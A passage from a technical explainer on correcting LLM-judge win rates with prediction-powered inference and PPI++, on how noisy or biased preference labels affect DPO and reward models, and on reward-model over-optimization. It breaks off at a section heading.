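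Suppose the judge picks A on 59% of 10,000 pairs. On the 200 calibration pairs, which people also labeled, the judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick A 50% of the time. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this 11-point difference from 59% and estimates that people would pick A 48% of the time.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, but only if the calibration pairs are a random sample of the same comparisons. Over many repetitions, $\hat p$ averages $p$ and the correction averages $w - p$, so their sum averages $w$. PPI can also include ties by scoring them as 0.5.

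Its variance shows how the two kinds of label contribute:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{w(1-q_1) + (1-w)(1-q_0) - (w-p)^2}{m}$$

More judge labels shrink only the first term. In the example, the second term makes up 98% of the variance, so raising the number of judge labels from 10,000 to infinity would reduce the standard error only from 3.51 points to 3.48.

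That is hardly better than the 3.53 points from human labels alone, and plain PPI can also do worse. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), this happens when the variance of the judge's labels is more than twice their covariance with the human labels. In a close contest, that means $J$ is below about 0.5, which is equivalent to the judge matching people on fewer than about 75% of pairs.

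Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's labels a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat w_{\lambda} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Y_j + \lambda\left(\hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat Y_j\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is plain PPI. Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two judge averages in the brackets estimate the same quantity and so their difference is zero on average.

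In the example, the judge picked A on 61% of the calibration pairs but on only 59% of the others. This suggests that the calibration sample happened to contain slightly too many pairs that favour A. PPI++ therefore lowers the human figure of 50% by part of that 2-point gap. The variance is smallest when

$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{(1+m/n)\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

which is about 0.5 here, so the estimate is 49%. If the judge's labels are unrelated to people's, the best $\lambda$ is zero and PPI++ ignores the judge. With a large enough calibration set, PPI++ is never less precise than human labels alone. In small samples it can be, because the evaluator also has to estimate $\lambda$.

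With unlimited judge labels, the variance of PPI++ falls to $w(1-w)(1-\rho^2)/m$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. Without the judge, reaching the same variance would take $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many human labels. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.26, so using the judge is equivalent to having at most 1.35 times as many human labels. The table compares the methods for this judge when the true win rate is 48%.

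| Method | Standard error with 200 human and 10,000 judge labels | Human labels needed for a 95% interval 10 points wide, with unlimited judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 384 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.1 points | 1,103 |
| PPI | 3.5 points | 372 |
| PPI++ | 3.1 points | 285 |

An evaluator would need about 4,900 human labels without the judge, or 3,600 with it, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 48% from 50%.

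*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports the same limit in a test on shopping search results. With 30 human-labelled queries, adding labels from Claude 3 Sonnet cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as adding 18 more human-labelled queries would have. Adding judge labels beyond about 100 per human label made little difference, so 3,000 judge-labelled queries worked almost as well as 60,000.

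### How the methods compare on Arena votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that, for binary labels and large random samples, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ is more precise than plain PPI, which is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. No other standard estimator can be more precise than PPI++ without further assumptions about the data.

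They also found an equivalent to PPI++ that is easier to picture. In the running example, people prefer A on 69% of the pairs where the judge picks A, and on 18% of those where it picks B. The judge picks A on 59% of all pairs and B on 41%, so weighting the two human rates by these shares gives an estimate that people prefer A on 48% of all pairs. When the judge gives graded scores instead of picking a winner, this approach can be more precise than PPI++, because it doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between the judge's scores and people's.

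A test on real data used Arena votes from three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, with between 414 and 494 votes each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, a tenth of the human votes formed the calibration set and the rest were hidden. The test measured how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate from all the human votes.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | How often it contained the human win rate |
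|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35–44 points | somewhat more than 90% |
| PPI++ | 27–30 points | about 90% |

Intervals from the uncorrected judge were unreliable. For Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they nearly always contained the human win rate when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but never when GPT-4o-mini was. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it because they covered most of the possible range.

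The PPI++ intervals were valid but no narrower than the human votes alone would have given. By a standard calculation, 41 to 49 votes alone give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with an estimated $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information. The correction protected the evaluator from the judges' bias, but on this evidence, using the judges did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

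### Reusing a calibration set

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, an evaluator can measure them once and use Rogan-Gladen to correct the win rates of new models without collecting more human labels. Lee and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the correction stays unbiased even if the new models win more or less often than the old ones. PPI would be biased in that case, because the judge's average error depends on how often each model wins.

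The assumption is doubtful for judges whose errors depend on length, style or authorship, since these differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studies what happens when it fails. If two models share one calibration set, the estimated difference between their scores is the judge's reported difference divided by $J$. Dividing by $J$ also magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models. Using PPI++ with a shared calibration set doesn't help, because the only $\lambda$ that removes the bias is $1/J$, which turns PPI++ into Rogan-Gladen.

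Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first is $J$, since a low value makes the corrected estimates unstable. The second is $\Delta J$, the difference between the judge's $J$ on the two models' answers. If $\Delta J$ is clearly different from zero, the models should not share a calibration set. Measuring it requires human labels for both models, which reduces the saving in human labels.

Fiedler tried this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using the answer key as the true labels. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning for each question. Two judges read the reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an older model whose answers had already been labeled. By the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on biology questions. The table gives estimates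 of this lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate sets | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

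The shared correction gave the wrong winner, as the uncorrected judges had, and made the error much larger. The diagnostics clearly indicated that the correction could fail. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. For the other judge, it was 0.18 and 0.53. PPI++ gave the right winner but overstated its lead. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so chance may explain part of the overstatement.

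A shared set can give a misleading result even when the diagnostics are acceptable. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost exactly equal, $J$ was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for $\Delta J$ included zero. Rogan-Gladen with a shared set still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

$\Delta J$ can be zero even when the correction is badly wrong. Suppose an evaluator measures a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.65 while comparing A with B, and then compares a new model, C, with B. C doesn't write unusually long answers, so both rates are now 0.75. People prefer C 48% of the time, and the judge picks it 49% of the time. Correcting the judge's figure with the old rates gives (0.49 + 0.65 − 1)/0.50, or 28%. $J$ is 0.5 in both comparisons, so an evaluator reusing a calibration set also has to check sensitivity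 and specificity separately.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues proved that PPI++ can't be improved much in the basic setting. If the human and judge labels are both binary and the calibration set is a random sample, no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of human labels by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$. This limit applies to methods that use only the labels and don't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt.

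They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. By their definition, this means that the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the model gives a good answer. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human labels still needs at least 500, even with unlimited judge labels.

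For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model, 10 each. It is most useful if it catches all 10 failures and wrongly rejects 10 good answers, in which case $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and each human label counts as 1.8 labels. If it instead misses five failures and rejects five good answers, $\rho^2$ is 0.20 and each human label counts as 1.25.

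The condition fits tests with right and wrong answers better than it fits close contests between chat models. A model that wins 48% of its comparisons has a score of 0.48, and most judges agree with people more often than that, so the factor-of-two limit is not guaranteed. The general limit of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ still applies. In a close contest with equal error rates, $\rho$ is about equal to $J$, so a judge has to match people on more than 85% of pairs to more than double the value of the human labels.

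Few judges have reached that level. In the tests by Dorner and colleagues, GPT-4 always stayed below a factor of two on MT-Bench, where experts supplied the gold labels. On MMLU, the strongest judges exceeded a factor of two only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Newer judges don't necessarily match human votes better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of comparisons between chat models. In a close contest, a judge with that accuracy would make 100 human labels worth about 116.

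Disagreement among people also limits the saving. In the earlier example, even a perfect judge matches single human votes on only 77% of pairs. In a close contest, this makes $\rho^2$ about 0.29, so the judge would save less than a third of the labels. Using majority votes as gold labels would raise the correlation, but each label would cost more.

An evaluator can cut the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong judge evaluates a weak model. According to Dorner and colleagues, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to four. They also found that letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped, but the reduction stayed below a factor of two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

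Another option is to accept a small bias, since the proof covers only unbiased methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but uses the human labels to restrict the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when done separately for pairs on which the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

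### What to report

A good report of a win rate based on a judge gives readers enough to see how much of the result comes from people. For the running example, it might read:

> People prefer A to B in an estimated 49% of comparisons, excluding ties (95% interval: 43% to 55%). We used PPI++ to combine 200 human labels on randomly chosen pairs with 10,000 judge labels. The judge labels alone gave an estimate of 59%. On the human-labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.63, and the squared correlation between its labels and the human labels was 0.24. The combined estimate is about as precise as one from 260 human labels alone.

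The last figure comes from a formula that Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends for planning a study as well as for reporting it:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\left(1 - m/N\right)}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of pairs, with or without human labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label is as informative as about 1.5 labels without the judge. In a close contest, a judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.4 matches people on about 82% of pairs, and one with a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 matches them on about 72%.

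Arawjo also advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition and never relying on fewer than 15. These minimums are meant to make the statistics work properly, but they don't ensure a precise result. Without the model judge's labels, a win rate based on 30 human labels has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The evaluator should also report the judge's exact version and prompt, who the human raters were, and how often they agreed. The correction moves the judge's win rate towards the one these raters would have produced, so it keeps any error they share. If the evaluator adjusted the judge's prompt after looking at human labels, those labels can't be part of the calibration set, because the judge will look more accurate on them than on new pairs and the correction will be too small.

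Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the pairs that people labelled, because the simple formulas above don't apply if, for example, people labelled only the pairs for which the judge's confidence was low. Most versions of PPI assume that earlier votes don't affect which models the evaluator compares next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes affect that choice.

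Even a judge that agrees closely with human raters needs the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Tests on its uncorrected labels still found a difference between two equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. In the sample report, the uncorrected judge gives A an 18-point lead over B. The corrected interval includes 50%, so the evaluator can't name a winner without more human labels.

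## How much do wrong training labels harm the trained model?

The corrections in the previous section fix a win rate, which is an average over many labels. Training uses each label individually, so each wrong one pushes the policy towards the worse answer, and usually nobody knows which labels are wrong. In the simplest case, a developer trains once on a fixed set of pairs. This leaves aside labels that get worse as the policy changes.

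### How random flips weaken the signal

Write a label as +1 if it favours the shorter of two answers and −1 if it favours the longer. Suppose gold labels favour the shorter answer in 55% of pairs, so that the average label is μ = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. If each label flips at random with probability $e$, the average becomes

$$(1-e)\,\mu + e\,(-\mu) = (1-2e)\,\mu$$

The average training step shrinks by the same factor. When DPO starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so a correct label and a wrong one on the same pair would change the policy by equal amounts in opposite directions. With a noise rate of 25%, one label in four is wrong and cancels one of the three correct ones, so the average step is half as large as it would be if every label were correct.

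Flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels weakens their average but leaves individual labels about as variable. The average of $n$ labels still has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so detecting the pattern as reliably takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels.

| Noise rate | Signal left | Labels needed to replace one gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 |
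| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

Labels that are 90% accurate keep 0.8 of the signal and labels that are 75% accurate keep 0.5, so one 90% label is worth (0.8/0.5)² ≈ 2.6 of the 75% labels. For the estimated preference for short answers to be 2.8 standard errors above zero, a developer needs about 780 gold labels, 1,230 labels of 90% accuracy or 3,140 of 75% accuracy. The 75% labels are better value than the 90% labels if each costs less than 39% as much, ignoring the cost of writing the extra answers and training on them.

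A label of 90% accuracy is worth 2.6 labels of 75% accuracy when the model is learning a pattern that gold labels follow only slightly more often than not. It is worth about five if gold labels follow the pattern on nearly every pair, because the 90% labels then vary much less than the 75% labels.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved in *Provably Robust DPO* that the same factor applies to a corrected version of DPO. With random flips, roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs are enough to guarantee the same quality. Their result covers simplified policies and assumes that the developer knows the flip rate. Large networks can also memorize individual labels, which the averages above don't account for. Most pairs have only one label, so a policy that trains on them for long enough can learn the wrong labels too.

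### Why more data doesn't fix systematic errors

Suppose a model judge favours long answers. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge is right on 95% of those. The shorter answer is better in the other 40%, and the judge is right on only 45% of those, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

When the shorter answer is better, the judge's noise rate $e$ is 55%, so the factor $1-2e$ is −0.1 and the average label favors the longer, worse answer. Adding more such pairs leaves the average at −0.1 and only reduces its standard error, from 0.03 with 1,000 pairs to 0.01 with 10,000. The policy therefore learns more firmly from the extra labels that longer answers are better, so 2.6 times as many labels from this judge can't replace labels of 90% accuracy.

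*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in simulations with a known true preference. Each answer had a few numerical features, and the true preference was a direction in the space of those features. The table shows the average angle between the true and learned directions for flip rates from 10% to 40%.

| Training labels and method | Random flips | Flips that depend on an irrelevant feature |
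|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 9° | 9° |
| Flipped labels, ordinary DPO loss | 22° | 34° |
| Flipped labels, loss corrected for the overall flip rate | 22° | 34° |

Correcting for the overall flip rate made the learned preference stronger, which brought its size closer to the truth, but left its direction unchanged.

### Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Researchers usually measure the harm by treating a set of labels as correct, flipping a chosen share of them and training on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this with DPO on T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that is small and old by current standards. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. They used a larger reward model, trained on human preferences, both to label the training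 pairs and to judge the trained model's answers against those it gave before DPO.

When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, the trained model still beat the model before training more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are random, it did slightly worse than the model before training.

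The signal-loss formula helps explain the shape of this curve. Raising the noise rate from 10% to 20% cuts each label's value from 64% to 36% of a gold label's. Raising it from 40% to 45% cuts the value from 4% to 1%. A model can still learn the main preferences from a large dataset that has lost a third of its information, but not from one that has lost 99%.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also found that three kinds of error did similar harm at the same noise rate. One flipped labels completely at random, one flipped them more often when the two answers were close in quality, and one added random noise to the reward model's scores. None of the three favoured answers with a particular feature, such as length, so the result doesn't show whether systematic errors would do more harm.

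In their October 2026 study, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from scores given by language models. They treated the original labels as correct and used DPO to train policies on both the original labels and versions with some labels flipped. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the policies' responses to 2,000 prompts, with ties counting as half a win. The policy trained on flipped labels won 45.9% of comparisons against the policy trained on the original labels when 10% of the labels were flipped, 41.7% when 20% were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were flipped.

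These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the opponent here is a fully trained policy instead of the starting model. Both studies found that, past some noise level, each additional 10 points of noise does more harm than the previous 10.

Reward models seem to tolerate randomly flipped labels well, at least when judged by whether they pick the right answer. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets, treating the original labels as correct. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the formula implies, but most stayed on the correct side of it.

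Stating a reward model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%, it keeps 93% of its accuracy but loses a fifth of its advantage over guessing.

The definition of noise also matters when comparing studies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* reports 2026 results in which a reward model's average score on RewardBench, a standard test, fell only from 84% to 76% at "50% corruption". The corruption replaced half of the labels with random ones, and a random label is right about half the time, so the noise rate was closer to 25%. When every label was random, the score was 53%. Scores fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

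Errors on close calls may do less harm than errors on clear ones, because the wrongly preferred answer is only slightly worse. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on labels that say which of two preferences is stronger, with gold labels taken from UltraFeedback's scores. Flipping labels uniformly at random lowered the policies' win rates. When the errors fell mainly on preferences of similar strength, win rates against ordinary DPO stayed near 56% or rose slightly as the noise increased. But these aren't ordinary preference labels, and the experiment didn't match the noise rates of the two conditions. The 2024 study, which did match them, didn't find that errors on close calls were less harmful.

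### Correcting for an average flip rate

The simplest repair is label smoothing, also called conservative DPO. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. If $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, the smoothed loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

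Label smoothing stops the policy from becoming too sure of any one label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2, and rises if the margin grows further. But smoothing weakens the training signal further instead of restoring what the flipped labels removed. Flipping a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average label by $1-2\varepsilon$, and smoothing with the same $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by $1-2\varepsilon$ again. With 30% flips and matching smoothing, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the original signal remains.

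Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that removes the bias, called robust DPO. It subtracts the reversed loss where smoothing adds it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the tomato example, the ordinary DPO loss was 0.55 with the correct label and 0.85 with the wrong one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the robust loss is 0.45 with the correct label and 0.95 with the wrong one. The correct label appears 80% of the time, so the average robust loss is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.55, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

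The correction works only on average. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.33 in this example, to the strength of every training step, so wrong labels also have a stronger effect. The added amount stays the same however large the margin becomes. A policy that can memorize individual labels can therefore keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of every label, including the wrong ones.

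Robust DPO removed almost all the harm from wrong labels in an easy test. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the gold standard and 40% of labels flipped. Ordinary DPO scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, label smoothing 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The researchers had removed pairs with close scores, which left unusually clear preferences.

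Luo and colleagues got weaker results. The table gives each policy's win rate against DPO trained on the unflipped labels, averaged over three training runs. They gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate. The last two methods are designed to detect which labels are wrong.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
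| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Label smoothing did worse than no repair, as expected from the double loss of signal. Robust DPO undid most of the damage when 10% of labels were flipped, but only about a third of it at 30%. It removes the bias but can't restore lost information, and at 30% flips each label carries only 16% as much information as a clean one.

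### Correcting pair by pair

Per-pair reweighting gives pairs with suspicious labels less influence on training, which would work better than treating all pairs alike if the method could tell which labels are wrong. At each step, GAPO, the method in Cho, Kim and Kim's *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), computes the small change to the policy that would most reduce its average margin over a batch of pairs. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins would fall furthest under that change. This assumes that wrong labels tend to produce such fragile margins.

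One study trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH with some labels flipped, either at random or systematically, and treated the original labels as correct. Models trained with GAPO ranked the test pairs most accurately under both kinds of flips. When the flips depended on length and trained the policy to prefer shorter answers, Dr.DPO, a rival method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO if at least 20% of the labels were wrong. A method that helps with random flips can therefore do harm when the flips are systematic.

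GAPO outperformed SimPO, a common alternative to DPO, both with and without added label noise. Mistral-7B policies trained on UltraFeedback scored 35.7% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO. With 20% of the labels randomly flipped, the scores were 27.8% and 25.1%. GAPO's score fell slightly more than SimPO's, so its advantage may not come mainly from handling noise. GAPO seems to be a better training method in general, at least in this test.

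Posterior label correction can also reverse a label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) starts with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's margin with the recent average. A high margin suggests that the label is correct, a very low margin suggests that it is flipped, and a margin near the average suggests that the pair is close to a tie. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a penalty on large margins, in proportions that reflect these three possibilities.

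Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO also uses the policy's margins but leaves most pairs unchanged. It gives each label a reliability score between 0 and 1 and lowers that score only when the policy's margin clearly contradicts the label. At 0.5 the pair has no effect on training, and below 0.5 it trains the policy to favor the response labeled as worse.

Both methods rely on the policy having already learned enough from the correct labels to identify the wrong ones. If a labeller consistently favours long answers, the policy learns to favour them too, and the labels that look wrong may be the correct ones. Cho, Ahn and Yun acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the policy and its reference model share a systematic error.

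In the table above, neither method performed worse as the flip rate rose, but both also beat DPO by 3 to 4 points when no labels were flipped. Some of their advantage may come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or from restraining the policy in a way that helps with any data.

Luo and colleagues found that with 30% of labels flipped, 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs. Only 30% of PLC-DPO's did, which is no better than chance, and it did no better than chance at lower flip rates either. PLC-DPO still performed as well as RW-DPO, so finding the wrong labels can't be the main reason for its success in this experiment. In their own tests with 20% of labels corrupted, Cho, Ahn and Yun found that PLC-DPO could partly distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones, giving the flipped pair a higher flip score about 73% of the time.

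Even a perfect method can't always tell from one label whether it was flipped. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time, and the only label favours B. It might be a mistake or the view of someone in the minority. Luo and colleagues prove that, if flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, a method that knew the 75% figure would still misjudge 25% of labels on such pairs. Asking a second person is the only way to learn more about that pair.

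Developers can also filter out doubtful pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs on which the gold reward model was at least 80% confident. Although this discarded more than half the data, it improved the policy when errors were more common on close pairs. It didn't help when labels were flipped purely at random. A developer who had that gold reward model could use its labels directly, so the gain shows what a very good filter might achieve.

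A small set of checked pairs is another possible guide. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes preparing sets of 256 and 512 pairs for a comparison method that learns how much weight to give each pair. Three language models reviewed the pairs, and the researchers reversed a label when all three marked it as wrong. Such a set can reveal random mistakes, but it keeps any error that the three models share with the original labeller.

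### Do artificial flips resemble real errors?

Random flips are equally likely on every pair, so they simulate careless clicking reasonably well, but they are a poor model of differences in taste or a biased judge.

The starting labels contain errors before researchers flip any. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a researcher flips another 20% at random, the total noise rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, not 40%, because some flips correct existing errors. An experiment with 20% flips may therefore measure the effect of going from 20% to 32% noise. The 2024 study avoids this problem because its gold reward model labelled every pair.

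Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tried to make the flips more realistic by letting their probability vary with the pair. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\bigl[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the policy's probability that the label is correct. A pair has no influence when $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.5, and its label counts in reverse above that. The method estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is and the policy's margin between them. It alternates between improving this estimate and training the policy.

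On one dataset, HH_Golden, these flips severely harmed ordinary DPO. With Pythia-1B as the policy, DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and the original labels treated as correct, DPO beat its starting model 87% of the time without added flips but only 34% with 10% of labels flipped. FA-DPO stayed at 89%. The drop for DPO is far larger than the drops random flips caused in the studies above, but the dataset and judge differ, and there was no run with random flips on the same data. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate varied irregularly: 67% with no flips, 56% with 20% of labels flipped and 64% with 40% flipped.

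These flips were still artificial. A formula with random starting weights gave each pair a flip probability, and the researchers flipped the label of every pair with a probability above 0.8. All the labels in one region of the data were therefore wrong, and a method that found the region could reverse them with little loss. FA-DPO used only the length features in these tests, but it used the same kind of formula that had produced the flips, and human errors are unlikely to be as easy to predict.

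The formula also can't represent a preference for longer answers, the best-documented bias of model judges, because it uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. It can represent a labeller who makes more mistakes on long answers. The length-dependent flips of Cho, Kim and Kim come closer to a real bias in this respect, although they favoured short answers.

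The runs without added flips are a more realistic test because the only errors are those already in the data. On UltraFeedback, FA-DPO ranked 73% of test pairs correctly and DPO 68%, but their win rates were almost identical, at 66.9% and 67.0%. On HH_Golden, FA-DPO's win rate was 88.7% and DPO's was 87.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 1,000 prompts.

A little evidence also comes from real human disagreement. Cho, Ahn and Yun applied PLC-DPO to MultiPref, a dataset in which several people labelled each pair. The average weight it gave to a tie was 0.081 when the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. These weights are in the right order, but the differences are too small to identify contested pairs reliably.

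## What happens to silver labels as the model being trained changes?

A reward model can label answers well when training starts and badly later, even though its parameters haven't changed. Developers fit it to answers from an early version of the policy, but training then moves the policy towards different answers, which the reward model also has to label.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

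Suppose answers to the tomato question improve with length up to 300 words and get worse beyond that. Early in training, the policy writes answers of 50 to 250 words. The longer answer in each pair is better, so a reward model that has learned "longer is better" labels every pair correctly. Training on these labels makes the policy's answers longer. When their lengths are spread evenly on both sides of 300 words, the reward model labels half the pairs correctly, and once every answer exceeds 300 words, it labels them all incorrectly.

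Extra labels on the early answers wouldn't correct the rule, because they are all consistent with it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. A reward model usually can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training it trades accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. The best fit for an early policy's answers is therefore generally not the best fit for a later policy's, even with unlimited labels.

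Accuracy can also fall because a trained policy's answers may resemble one another more closely, which makes each pair harder to judge. Researchers can separate the two causes by testing an old reward model and an updated one on the same pairs from late in training.

### Over-optimization

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the proxy, the reward model that the policy trained on, kept rising. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

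The gold score followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. The peak comes at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score reaches 1.36 at a distance of 2.7 and is back to zero at 7.4.

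Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could train on them for longer before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not raise the peak gold score, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

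They also used the curve to predict the benefit of refreshing the reward model. If a developer splits the same distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh gold labels before each one, the final score becomes

$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

In the example, four rounds that each stop at their own peak would add 1.36 per round, for a total of 5.4. This prediction assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed across rounds.

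### What refreshing achieves in practice

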